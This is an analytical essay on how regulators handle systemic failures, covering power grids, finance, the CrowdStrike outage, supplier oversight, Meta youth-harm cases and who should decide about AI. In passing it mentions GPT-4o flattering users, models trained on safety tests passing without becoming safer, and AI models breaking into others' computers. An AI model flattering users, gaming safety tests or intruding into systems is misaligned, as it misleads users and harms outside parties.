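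When a line switches off, its load moves instantly to other lines. If those overload, they disconnect to avoid damage, which puts more load on the remaining lines. Shortly after 4 p.m. the failures spread beyond Ohio, and within about seven minutes much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario had lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that the blackout affected an area with 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Most of those people bought their electricity from other companies and had no say in how FirstEnergy trimmed its trees. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

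The industry already had a rule meant to prevent this. Under the "N−1" rule, a grid must be able to survive the loss of its most important line or generator. In simplified form,

total capacity − capacity of the largest element ≥ demand

A city that needs 900 megawatts could meet the rule with three lines of 450 megawatts each. After losing one, operators have 30 minutes to prepare the grid for the next loss. Just before the first Ohio line failed, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, including that one. After it failed, FirstEnergy did nothing to restore the margin. The second line failed only 27 minutes later, so even a company that used the full 30 minutes could have been unprepared. Operators following the rule plan for one loss at a time, but neglected trees can disable several lines on the same hot afternoon.

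The rule was also voluntary. Utilities had founded the North American Electric Reliability Council after a 1965 blackout, and it relied on peer pressure. Investigators found seven violations of its policies in 2003, but the council could not punish them. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force therefore first recommended mandatory rules with substantial penalties. Congress agreed in 2005, and from 2007 a company could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. Florida Power & Light later paid $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

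North America hasn't had a cascade as large since, but such events are too rare for this to prove that the penalties are the reason. A single cause can still disable many generating units at once, as extreme cold did to hundreds in Texas in February 2021. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm. Regulators then added requirements to prepare power plants for winter.

### Companies whose failure spreads

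Financial losses can spread in a similar way. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund, which savers treated almost like a bank account, had a little over 1% of its money in Lehman's debt. The loss pushed the value of its shares below the dollar that savers expected, and investors rushed to withdraw from it and from similar funds. Those funds had also been making short-term loans to ordinary companies, so businesses with no connection to Lehman found it harder to borrow. US unemployment rose from 5% before the recession to 10% in October 2009. Lehman's collapse was only one of the causes, but many of the people who lost their jobs had never dealt with an investment bank.

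Congress responded to the 2008 financial crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which automatically put large banks under stricter supervision. The act also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which can designate other financial companies for supervision by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, if their distress could threaten the country's financial stability. Designated companies must meet stricter rules on matters such as capital (money that can absorb losses) and must plan how they could close without a rescue.

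The council looks for three ways a company's distress could spread. Its lenders and trading partners could lose what it owes them. It could sell assets so quickly that prices fall for other holders of similar assets, or it could stop providing a service that nobody else can readily replace. Losing such a service is also the main worry with a power grid or a software supplier.

In December 2014 the council voted nine to one to designate the insurer MetLife. MetLife sued and won. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, the federal judge, Collyer (2016), found that the council had broken with its own guidance without admitting it. The council had promised in that guidance to consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, but had treated MetLife's vulnerability as irrelevant. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. That cost would have been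 difficult to estimate because the Federal Reserve hadn't yet written the specific rules MetLife would have to follow.

The ruling was reasonable about the council's broken promise, but an official finding that an insurer is likely to fail could start the rush of withdrawals that regulators fear. The N−1 rule avoids this problem because it applies to every line, regardless of how likely it is to fail.

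The government dropped its appeal of the MetLife ruling in January 2018. By October that year the council had also released the three other companies with the same designation. One of them, GE Capital, had sold most of its business partly to escape designation, so even a temporary designation can make a company less dangerous. A proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would make designation a last resort, after attempts to regulate the risky activity wherever it occurs. The council would have to weigh costs and benefits and estimate how likely the company was to get into trouble. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that these steps are consistent with the MetLife decision.

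Regulating activities is fairer to individual companies, and it can catch a risk that many small firms create together. It works less well if the danger comes from one company's size and connections. Automatic thresholds can also miss a dangerous company. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, and Congress had raised the threshold for the strictest automatic rules to $250 billion five years earlier. Within days, regulators decided that the bank's failure threatened the banking system, and they protected all its depositors. The threshold of 45 million users in the EU's rules for online platforms could miss an important service in the same way.

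### Testing for a disaster that hasn't happened

Regulators also use stress tests, in which they imagine a severe recession and calculate how much each large bank would lose. Suppose the recession would reduce a bank's capital from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 8%. Leaving aside dividends and some extra charges, the bank must hold at least 8.5% in capital, which is the 4.5% minimum plus the 4 points it would lose. Unlike a crash test, which examines whether a car protects the people in it, a stress test puts all the large banks through the same recession, which is closer to what happens in a real crisis.

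On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes meant to make its stress test more open and its capital requirements less volatile. The board voted 6–1 to average results over two years and to invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). If a bank's losses were 4 points one year and 6 the next, it would now hold capital based on the average of 5.

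Publishing the Federal Reserve's stress-test models lets outsiders find mistakes in them. It also helps banks choose investments that do well in the test, and if they all choose the same ones, the next crisis could hit them all at once. AI developers face a similar choice about publishing their safety tests, since a model trained on a test may pass it without becoming safer.

### One faulty file

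Early on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to Windows computers running its software. The file required the program to check a 21st piece of information when the program had supplied only 20. The program tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and because it ran in the most privileged part of Windows, its failure crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had disabled about 8.5 million machines. Staff had to repair many of them by hand.

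The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. A spare computer was no help if it ran the same software. Some customers had chosen to stay one version behind to avoid faulty releases, but that setting didn't apply to the kind of file in this update.

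Few of the stranded passengers had chosen CrowdStrike or could have known that their airline used it. Some sued the company, and a federal judge in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025 because federal airline law overrode their claims. Delta, which had a contract with CrowdStrike, has had more success keeping its own suit from being dismissed.

The outage did not lead to a new US law comparable to the one on grid reliability. CrowdStrike promised to release such files in stages and give customers more control over them. If it had first sent the faulty file to a random 1% of the machines it eventually disabled, about 85,000 would have crashed. Microsoft began helping security companies move their programs out of the most privileged part of Windows.

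Releasing an update in stages is risky when it fixes a security flaw, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw and then attack everyone still waiting for the update. Google reported in November 2026 that hackers were using language models to do this, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article. AI therefore makes it more dangerous to install a patch slowly, even though the CrowdStrike failure showed the danger of installing one everywhere at once.

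The article covers several outages that November. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, and the company blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had problems the following week.

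The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its own. The one reported connection to AI is indirect. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations hurried to patch them. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems, including some at the NSA, did not come back up after the patching. The outages are weak evidence about AI, but they show how little it takes to stop a widely used service. In the *Fortune* commentary *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) found it more frightening that nobody had attacked than if somebody had.

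### A duty to serve

Infrastructure can also harm people when its owner won't let them use it, even if it works perfectly. Under the old English law of common carriage, a ferryman or innkeeper had to serve any traveller who could pay a reasonable price. Congress applied similar duties to railways in 1887, partly because a farmer whose town had only one railway had to accept whatever it charged. It later extended them to telephone companies. Product law has no equivalent duty, so a furniture shop can generally stop supplying a customer whenever it likes.

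US law doesn't always extend this duty to newer networks. In January 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Communications Commission could not regulate broadband providers as common carriers.

A dispute in June 2025 shows why some AI customers might want such protection. Windsurf, which made a programming tool, said Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude models. OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

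A strict duty to serve everyone would be dangerous if it stopped a developer from cutting off someone using its model to plan attacks. Common carriers have long been able to refuse dangerous goods, so a law could allow refusals on published safety grounds but not against a competitor's customers. A company could still present a commercial refusal as a safety decision. Such regulation can also protect the incumbent. For decades, for example, US regulators let the telephone monopoly AT&T stop customers from attaching other companies' devices to its network.

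### Supervising the supplier

A bank's regulator can order the bank to manage its suppliers carefully, but one bank has little power over a cloud company that serves thousands of others. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets financial regulators supervise such suppliers directly. Banks and insurers must report which technology companies they rely on. Regulators then decide which suppliers are critical, based on how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether those customers use the supplier for essential work, and how hard it would be to replace.

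The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on it, though banks can also get AI models through those cloud companies. Supervisors can inspect a listed company and fine it for withholding information, but they can only recommend how it should reduce its risks. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the company's services. That threat is least credible against the most critical suppliers, because the order could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

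American examiners have approached AI mainly through the banks. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published a framework for examining how they use AI (OCC (2026) calls it "Super Intelligence"). The framework sensibly bases risk on what a system can do rather than how advanced it is. A simple program that can move money may need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts memos. But examining banks one at a time may not reveal whether many of them depend on the same model. State attorneys general had warned Congress in September that AI threatened the financial system (Pape, 2026).

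### Are AI models infrastructure?

Here, a service counts as infrastructure if many people depend on it, they have few substitutes, and a single failure can affect most of them at once. AI models clearly have many users, but it is harder to judge whether those users could switch.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that three companies received 88% of what businesses spent on language models in 2025. Applying the N−1 rule to these figures means supposing that one supplier fails. If its share is s, the others must increase their work by s / (1 − s) to replace it.

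| Supplier that fails | Estimated share of spending | Extra work for all the others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 67% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 37% |
| Google | 21% | 27% |

Spending is a crude measure of work, and these shares are a year old. One business can switch to a competitor in minutes, but a large supplier's customers probably can't all switch on the same morning. Chips are expensive, so suppliers have little reason to keep that much capacity idle. On 4 June 2024, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity both failed within hours of a ChatGPT outage. Displaced users may have overloaded them, though nobody confirmed it.

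Rival models can also share a supplier. On 18 November 2025, an oversized file disrupted Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. ChatGPT and Claude both became unavailable to many people, so a customer who paid for one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both.

The case that AI models are not yet infrastructure is fairly strong. A ChatGPT outage in June 2025 lasted more than ten hours and annoyed many people, but it did far less harm than a ten-hour blackout would, because most people could wait, use another chatbot or do the work themselves. A business can also download a model and run it on its own computers, where no developer can switch it off, whereas few households can generate all their own electricity. When Windsurf lost most of its direct access to Claude, it bought some access through other companies and offered its customers a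 discount on a Google model. Treating a few developers as utilities now could also discourage the new competitors that make switching possible.

Doing the work without AI may become harder, however. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before they began using the tool to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. If the fall reflects a loss of skill, doctors at a hospital that switches its AI off would find fewer growths than they did before the hospital adopted it.

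Spare capacity also doesn't help when a model keeps running but gives bad answers. GPT-4o stayed online while it was flattering users, so nothing would have prompted a customer to switch to a backup.

AI models in general don't yet meet the test, but a particular hospital or bank may already depend on one as heavily as it does on electricity. To find out, it could switch the model off for a day, with staff ready to step in, and measure what stops. A regulator would also need to know how many other institutions use the same supplier. European financial regulators already collect that information for technology contracts. In the United States, the oversight council heard from its AI working group in July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The council could begin by asking banks which models they couldn't do without.

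## Media platforms in the courts and under European law

The harm that social media may do to teenagers is harder to notice than a blackout because it builds up slowly and has many other possible causes. It can also come from products that work as their makers intend. In 2026, American courts considered whether Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was legally responsible for such harm, both to one user and to the public of a whole state. European law instead gives large platforms continuing duties, whether or not anyone has proved an injury.

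| | Personal injury suit | Public nuisance suit | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually brings the case | An injured user | A state or city | The European Commission |
| What they must show | Careless design was a substantial factor in that user's injury | The company's conduct unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public | The company failed in a duty, such as assessing and reducing risks |
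| What can follow | Damages | Orders to stop the harm, and money to repair it | Binding promises, orders and fines |
| Which companies it covers | Those the user sues | Those the state sues | Every platform above the size threshold |

### One user's injury

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, half as compensation and half as punishment. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), Kaley had used YouTube since she was six. She testified that constantly comparing herself with others online had left her with depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in her appearance.

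Meta's 70% share of the $6 million award was $4.2 million. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts the company's 2025 profit at about $60 billion, which means Meta earned $4.2 million roughly every 37 minutes. The verdict matters more as a test for about 2,000 similar suits. If each ended in the same award, the total would be $12 billion, though juries are unlikely to treat them all alike.

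Kaley's lawyers had to overcome Section 230, a 1996 federal law under which a website generally isn't liable for what its users post. They argued that her injury came from features the companies had designed themselves, such as autoplay, constant notifications and endlessly scrolling feeds. Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the case go to trial. In a ruling quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies accountability*, Kuhl wrote that a company could still be liable for a feature even if the harmful content it kept the user watching was someone else's.

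*Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta*, an article on the technology news site Techdirt, argues against this distinction. It says nobody would get hooked on an Instagram with the same feed and notifications if every video showed paint drying. On this view, the design has no effect without the posts, and Section 230 protects companies from liability for the posts. The article argues that Section 230 will protect almost nothing if courts treat every choice about how to present posts as product design.

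The paint example shows that the harm depends on content as well as design, but it doesn't show that design adds nothing. A magazine full of the same photographs would come to an end, and it wouldn't wake its reader at night. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, a law professor says that courts distinguish between what a book contains and how a publisher prints it, though the boundary is unsettled. Techdirt's argument about cost is better. Courts used to dismiss most such cases early under Section 230, and a small forum for people with a rare disease can't afford a six-week trial, even if it would win.

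The other dispute was over causation. Kaley's medical records described abuse at home, and her therapist had never noted social media as a factor in her problems. The jury had to find only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor", not the main one. Techdirt objects that nobody can separate social media's effect from the effects of everything else in a troubled life, whereas an engineer can trace a crash to failed brakes.

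Statistics can't settle a case like Kaley's. New Mexico high school students who used social media more than once an hour in 2023 were 23% more likely than other students to have persistent feelings of sadness or hopelessness, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Suppose heavy use caused the whole of that difference. Of every 123 heavy users with such feelings, 100 would have had them anyway, so the chance that heavy use was responsible in any one case would be

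23 / 123 ≈ 19%

This leaves out people who would have been sad anyway but whom the platform made sadder, and a jury also hears evidence about the individual plaintiff. But even if the harm to the population were real, most injured users would struggle to prove their case from the population figures alone. A state that sues on behalf of the public doesn't have to identify the 23 people.

Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and Google said it would too (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Higher courts may still reject the argument about design.

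### A penalty for each person misled

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 for deceiving consumers and creating a public nuisance. A jury heard the deception claim and found 75,000 violations on 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict. The judge had told jurors to count people under 18 who used the platforms because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The jury set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in all.

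Penalties charged per violation can become very large. In a separate New Mexico case over what Meta had told Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, a jury counted 43,899,720 violations, roughly 20 for every resident of the state. At $5,000 each, Meta would have owed $219 billion. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that a judge reduced this to $25 billion on 21 October, or about $570 per violation.

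These sums reflect how many times a company misled people, which is a poor guide to how much harm it did. They also leave out harm to people who never used the product, such as a teacher who spends the morning sorting out a fight that began on Instagram.

### Harm as pollution

Public nuisance law can take account of that teacher. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public. If a polluter spoils a stream for 50 landowners who draw water from it, each has a private complaint, but the pollution becomes a public nuisance if it kills the fish in a river where anyone may fish. New Mexico courts have applied the idea to a rowdy dance hall, a smoky junkyard and a city sewage plant that contaminated groundwater.

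After a second trial without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August 2026 that Meta had created a public nuisance. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory to argue for a limited remedy. They said a court can make a factory stop its emissions and clean up, but shouldn't close it or charge its owner for unrelated illness. Biedscheid agreed, but also used the comparison against Meta, describing the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as its pollution.

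The harm reached the public through schools, hospitals and the police. A child psychiatrist described children sleeping in emergency room hallways while they waited for a psychiatric bed. The commander of a state police unit on internet crimes against children testified that officers needed a warrant to open about 75% of Meta's reports of suspected abuse, because nobody at Meta had looked at them first, and most turned out to be useless.

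Some of the evidence also concerned Meta's own conduct more than its users' speech. In a 2019 internal test, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. The paint-drying argument is weak here because Instagram's own recommendations put the teenagers in danger.

The factory comparison is limited because smoke harms everyone downwind, while a platform harms some users, helps others and affects outsiders mainly through them. Biedscheid accepted that Meta's services help people keep in touch, find support and run small businesses. Courts also disagree about how far nuisance law reaches. A California appeals court upheld its use against makers of lead paint in 2017, and Biedscheid relied on that decision. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law didn't cover the marketing and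 sale of a lawful product. Meta has said it will appeal Biedscheid's ruling.

### How much of the harm is due to social media

The state's main statistical witness, Zachary Ward, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they wouldn't have had without social media. These children made up 21% of all those in the age group with any mental health concern. These figures imply that nearly half of the age group had at least one concern, so the category was broad. It seems to have included sleeping less than eight hours.

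For symptoms of depression, Ward attributed 26% of cases to social media. Researchers usually calculate such a share as

p(R − 1) / [1 + p(R − 1)]

where p is the proportion of people exposed and R is how many times likelier they are to have the condition. If 70% of teenagers are exposed and R is 1.5, the share is 0.35 / 1.35, or 26%. But suppose half of the extra risk exists because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. R would then be 1.25 and the share would fall to 15%. Ward adjusted for other causes that the state's 2023 survey had recorded and reviewed the wider research, but a survey taken at one time can't establish which came first, the depression or the scrolling.

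Facebook reached US colleges at different times, which gave researchers a better comparison, and their study suggests a smaller effect. If Facebook raised the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, it accounted for about 7% of cases afterwards. The study covered older students and a much simpler product, so it doesn't refute Ward, but it is a reason to treat the 26% figure with caution.

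Meta's experts testified that the research doesn't definitively establish that social media causes mental illness. Biedscheid considered that standard too strict, because a civil court decides on the weight of the evidence. That is the right test for a court, though it means a judge can reasonably find a cause that many scientists would still call unproven. Biedscheid also wrote that, even setting aside Ward's percentages, features built to hold teenagers' attention at all hours would very probably increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep.

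Techdirt goes too far the other way when it says that researchers have failed every time they looked for a causal link. Its follow-up the next week, *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise*, quotes a newsletter by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina and the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who find "some, but not much, causal evidence of harm". Nesi thinks social media is very unlikely to make an average, healthy teenager mentally ill but seriously harms a small number.

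A small proportion of users can still mean many people. About 195,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month in early 2024. If it seriously harmed 5% of them, nearly 10,000 teenagers would need help, which could easily overwhelm a state already short of psychiatrists. Nesi's view therefore doesn't rule out a public nuisance, but it suggests concentrating on vulnerable users.

### What one court wouldn't order

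New Mexico had asked for $3.7 billion, according to Claims Journal's *New Mexico Seeks $3.7B, Changes to Meta Platforms in Youth Harm Trial* (2026). Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. The judge cut the state's plan from 15 years to five, refused to make Meta pay for new clinics, and reduced the amount further because other companies shared the blame.

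For users under 18, Meta must also:

- limit use to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram
- stop most push notifications at night and during school hours
- hide the number of likes unless a parent agrees to show it
- stop recommending their accounts to adults they aren't connected to
- prevent romantic or sexual conversations with its AI chatbots

The time limit works out to about three hours a day. It would affect the heaviest 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users, who spent at least 290 minutes a day on the site according to Meta's data, but not someone who spends two unhappy hours a day on Instagram. The limit is sensible if Nesi is right that serious harm falls on a few extreme users, but it won't prevent most of the harm if that comes from small effects on ordinary users, as in Rose's prevention paradox.

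Biedscheid found that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations help make the platforms hard to stop using, but did not restrict them. One reason was that rivals who weren't in court use the same features, so restricting only Meta's could badly damage its business. The judge also feared violating Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because these features determine how users see other people's posts. The judge was willing to restrict notifications and like counts, which have less to do with content. Techdirt's speech objection did not defeat the lawsuit, but it had a large effect on the remedy.

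Restricting one company also raises a public health concern, because a teenager who reaches Meta's 90-hour limit can open TikTok instead. In 2024, half of American teenagers used Instagram daily, 73% used YouTube and 57% used TikTok. In the Chicago challenge, students who cut back on TikTok and Instagram spent most of the time they saved on other social apps.

The judge made the same point about age checks. Strict checks would drive users to other platforms, and the court had no power over app stores and phone companies, which might verify ages more easily. Biedscheid wrote that Congress, state legislatures or regulators would have to deal with industry-wide problems.

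The court also rejected most of the state's encryption demands, which Techdirt had feared would make everyone's messages less secure. Meta may keep encrypting WhatsApp and Facebook messages, but it can't restore end-to-end encryption on Instagram, where the company had already dropped it. The changes apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

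### A settlement that depends on competitors

Three weeks later, on 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, as News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports. Four states had just begun a trial against Meta in Oakland, California. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and suits by individuals and school districts continue.

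Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that only $12 billion of this is guaranteed. Meta will owe the remaining $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent restrictions on teenagers and comparable payments. In that case Meta must also lengthen its night-time block for teenagers and tighten its daily time limit.

This is a clever answer to the problem that stopped Biedscheid. Meta accepts some limits now and stricter ones once its competitors can't take advantage of them. The arrangement also gives the states a $5 billion incentive to pursue those competitors. That may be somewhat unhealthy, because state officials now have a financial interest in spreading rules that Meta helped to write, whether or not those rules work.

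Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised, and Meta must hide their like counts by default. Within a year it must also be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set degree of accuracy. The settlement doesn't address infinite scroll. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can require a plan to correct a serious weakness, but its recommendations are otherwise not binding. The states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents and the researchers who could advise the next court may never learn whether the changes helped.

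Even the guaranteed payment is about a fifth of Meta's 2025 profit, large enough to matter to the company. But three attorneys and an executive can agree on a settlement without asking the teenagers who use the product. Law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Techdirt, objects that communities that benefit from social media had no voice in the trials. A gay teenager in a hostile town may lose something from a restriction that helps a classmate sleep, and legislators can at least hold hearings to listen to both.

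### Continuing duties in Europe

EU legislators have already set rules for the whole industry in the Digital Services Act. A very large platform must assess at least once a year whether its design or use could spread illegal content or damage fundamental rights, elections, public health or children's well-being. It must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds, pay for an independent audit and publish reports on the results. Approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta.

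The Act also requires a platform to assess a new feature before launching it if the feature is likely to have a critical effect on these risks. In April 2024 TikTok launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos and could exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission suspected that TikTok hadn't properly assessed the risk of addiction and threatened to suspend the rewards. It didn't have to prove that the scheme had made a particular child ill. TikTok suspended the rewards itself two days after the Commission opened its case, and that August it made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU.

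Most enforcement has been slower. The Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and took two years to impose a €120 million fine. X had misled users with its blue checkmarks, kept an inadequate public record of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to data. These are failures of transparency, which are easier to prove than damage to health.

Users in the EU can also choose a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, a right the Act gave them three years before the American settlement. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easier to find and to stop switching Dutch users back to the personalised feed.

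In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law because the company hadn't properly assessed or reduced the risk of addiction. Most of these are features that Biedscheid left alone. The Commission suggested that TikTok might have to turn off infinite scroll over time and introduce effective breaks. TikTok rejected the finding. The Commission also investigates companies one at a time, but TikTok's large competitors are bound by the same duty, so TikTok has less reason to complain that they can carry on as before.

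The size threshold also largely addresses Techdirt's worry about small websites, because they are exempt from the strictest duties. Speech remains a concern because the Act requires platforms to consider negative effects on "civic discourse", a phrase vague enough that a company afraid of a fine might suppress lawful political posts. Restricting a 2 a.m. notification is much less likely to have this effect.

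The larger weakness is that a company writes its own risk assessment and chooses and pays its auditor, while the Act sets no limit on how much harm is acceptable. An auditor can confirm that a platform considered teenagers' mental health without finding out whether it got worse. There is little evidence so far on whether any of these changes has improved teenagers' mental health.

### Testing products for harm to health

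New Mexico's request for an independent monitor also failed because there was no standard. Biedscheid wrote that a factory monitor usually measures known pollutants against known limits, whereas the state's proposed monitor would have decided which pollutants to measure and how much of each was acceptable.

In 2023, Lubin and Gilbert had proposed a way to supply such measurements. Lubin testified as an expert at the New Mexico trial that Meta's public reports on rule-breaking measured the company's ability to detect problems, not how common those problems were.

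Technology companies already give their product teams growth targets. Lubin and Gilbert want the same teams to measure population health in their product trials, under a standard of doing no harm. As long as a product met that standard, the company could maximise profit or pursue any other goal. Companies could adopt the system voluntarily, or governments could require it. Lubin and Gilbert chose mental health and trust in society as the first subjects because they think there is enough agreement on both to keep the choice of measures from becoming a partisan fight.

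They also argue that society needs to be able to observe a harmful connection before it can fully explain the cause. Public health has often worked this way. In 1854 the London doctor John Snow linked cholera to water from a particular pump, decades before most doctors accepted that a bacterium caused the disease.

Suppose a company wants to release a new feed and 1.0% of its users normally become seriously depressed over three months. A regulator says that the feed must not raise this by more than 0.05 percentage points. The company gives the new feed to a million users and keeps another million on the old one. To be reasonably sure of meeting the limit, it could release the feed only if

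observed rise + 1.64 × √[2p(1 − p) / n] < 0.05 points

where p is the normal rate and n is the number of users in each group. The second term allows for chance and comes to about 0.023 points, so the feed would pass if the observed rise was below 0.027 points.

A company could still do a lot of harm in small steps. If 20 updates each raised the rate of serious depression by 0.02 percentage points, most would pass, but together they would raise it from 1.0% to 1.4%. Among 100 million users, that is 400,000 more people with serious depression. To detect the combined effect, the company would need to keep some users, ideally whole schools or towns, on the old design for a year or more and compare them with everyone else. At the New Mexico trial, Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, testified that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments instead.

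Making these tests compulsory could also solve a serious problem with relying on liability alone. The plaintiffs' best evidence came from Meta's own research, and Techdirt fears that company lawyers will conclude it's safer not to investigate. A company can't protect itself by staying ignorant if the law requires it to measure the harm and show the results to a regulator.

The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to assess a risky feature before they launch it, and the Commission could treat a trial of this kind as the normal way to do so. The Commission would still have to make a political judgement about how large a rise in depression is acceptable in return for a feed that people enjoy.

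## Arguments and legal proposals on who decides about AI

Whoever decides how much extra depression to accept in return for an enjoyable social media feed is choosing for millions of people. Powerful AI models require similar choices, and the company that built the model usually makes them. For example, OpenAI itself decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its safety tests. Customers, expert agencies, legislatures, courts and international bodies could each take over some of these decisions.

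### Six candidates

Whoever decides about AI should know what a model can do, be accountable to the people it affects, act in time, and have nothing to gain from a particular decision. None of the six candidates does well on all four criteria.

| Who decides | Knowledge | Accountability to those affected | Speed | Freedom from conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best | Weak beyond customers and shareholders | Hours or days | Poor |
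| Users, through the market | Good about their own experience | None to non-users | Fast for obvious faults | Fair, though others bear some of the costs |
| Expert agency | Good if it can hire and see the data | Indirect, through elected officials | Weeks to years | Depends on its funding and staff |
| Legislature | Limited | Strong, but only to its own voters | Usually years | Mixed, because of donors and lobbyists |
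| Court | Good on one case, after the evidence is in | Open to people who can show an injury | Years | Good |
| International body | Whatever governments share | Weak, through governments | Usually slowest | Poor when countries compete |

Only Anthropic could have searched its 481 million transcripts for further break-ins, and OpenAI replaced its flattering update within days. But a developer bears the whole loss of revenue from delaying a launch, while much of the harm from a bad launch falls on outsiders. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the newsletter writer Lorica (2026) is generally cautious about new rules but doubts that a laboratory's own assessment is enough to decide whether a model is safe to help build its successor.

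Customers can quickly punish a company for faults they notice, but many users liked the flattering update, and students kept using TikTok even though many would have paid for everyone to leave. If a model breaks into another company's computers, that company may not be a customer of the developer and so may have no subscription to cancel.

Judges have no stake in the product and can make a company hand over documents, but they act late. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 and waited 32 months for the nuisance ruling, which couldn't bind Meta's competitors.

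Legislatures are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. But legislatures can act quickly, as Congress did in 2008 when it approved a $700 billion rescue of the banks within two weeks of the Treasury's request. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) suggest that Congress might also act quickly on AI, but consider the states more likely to do so.

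An international body could in principle represent everyone, but governments seldom give one much power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has only a weak role in reactor safety. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is more encouraging. It limits each country's total production and use, and a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can tighten those limits for every member. It helped that few companies made the chemicals and that substitutes existed.

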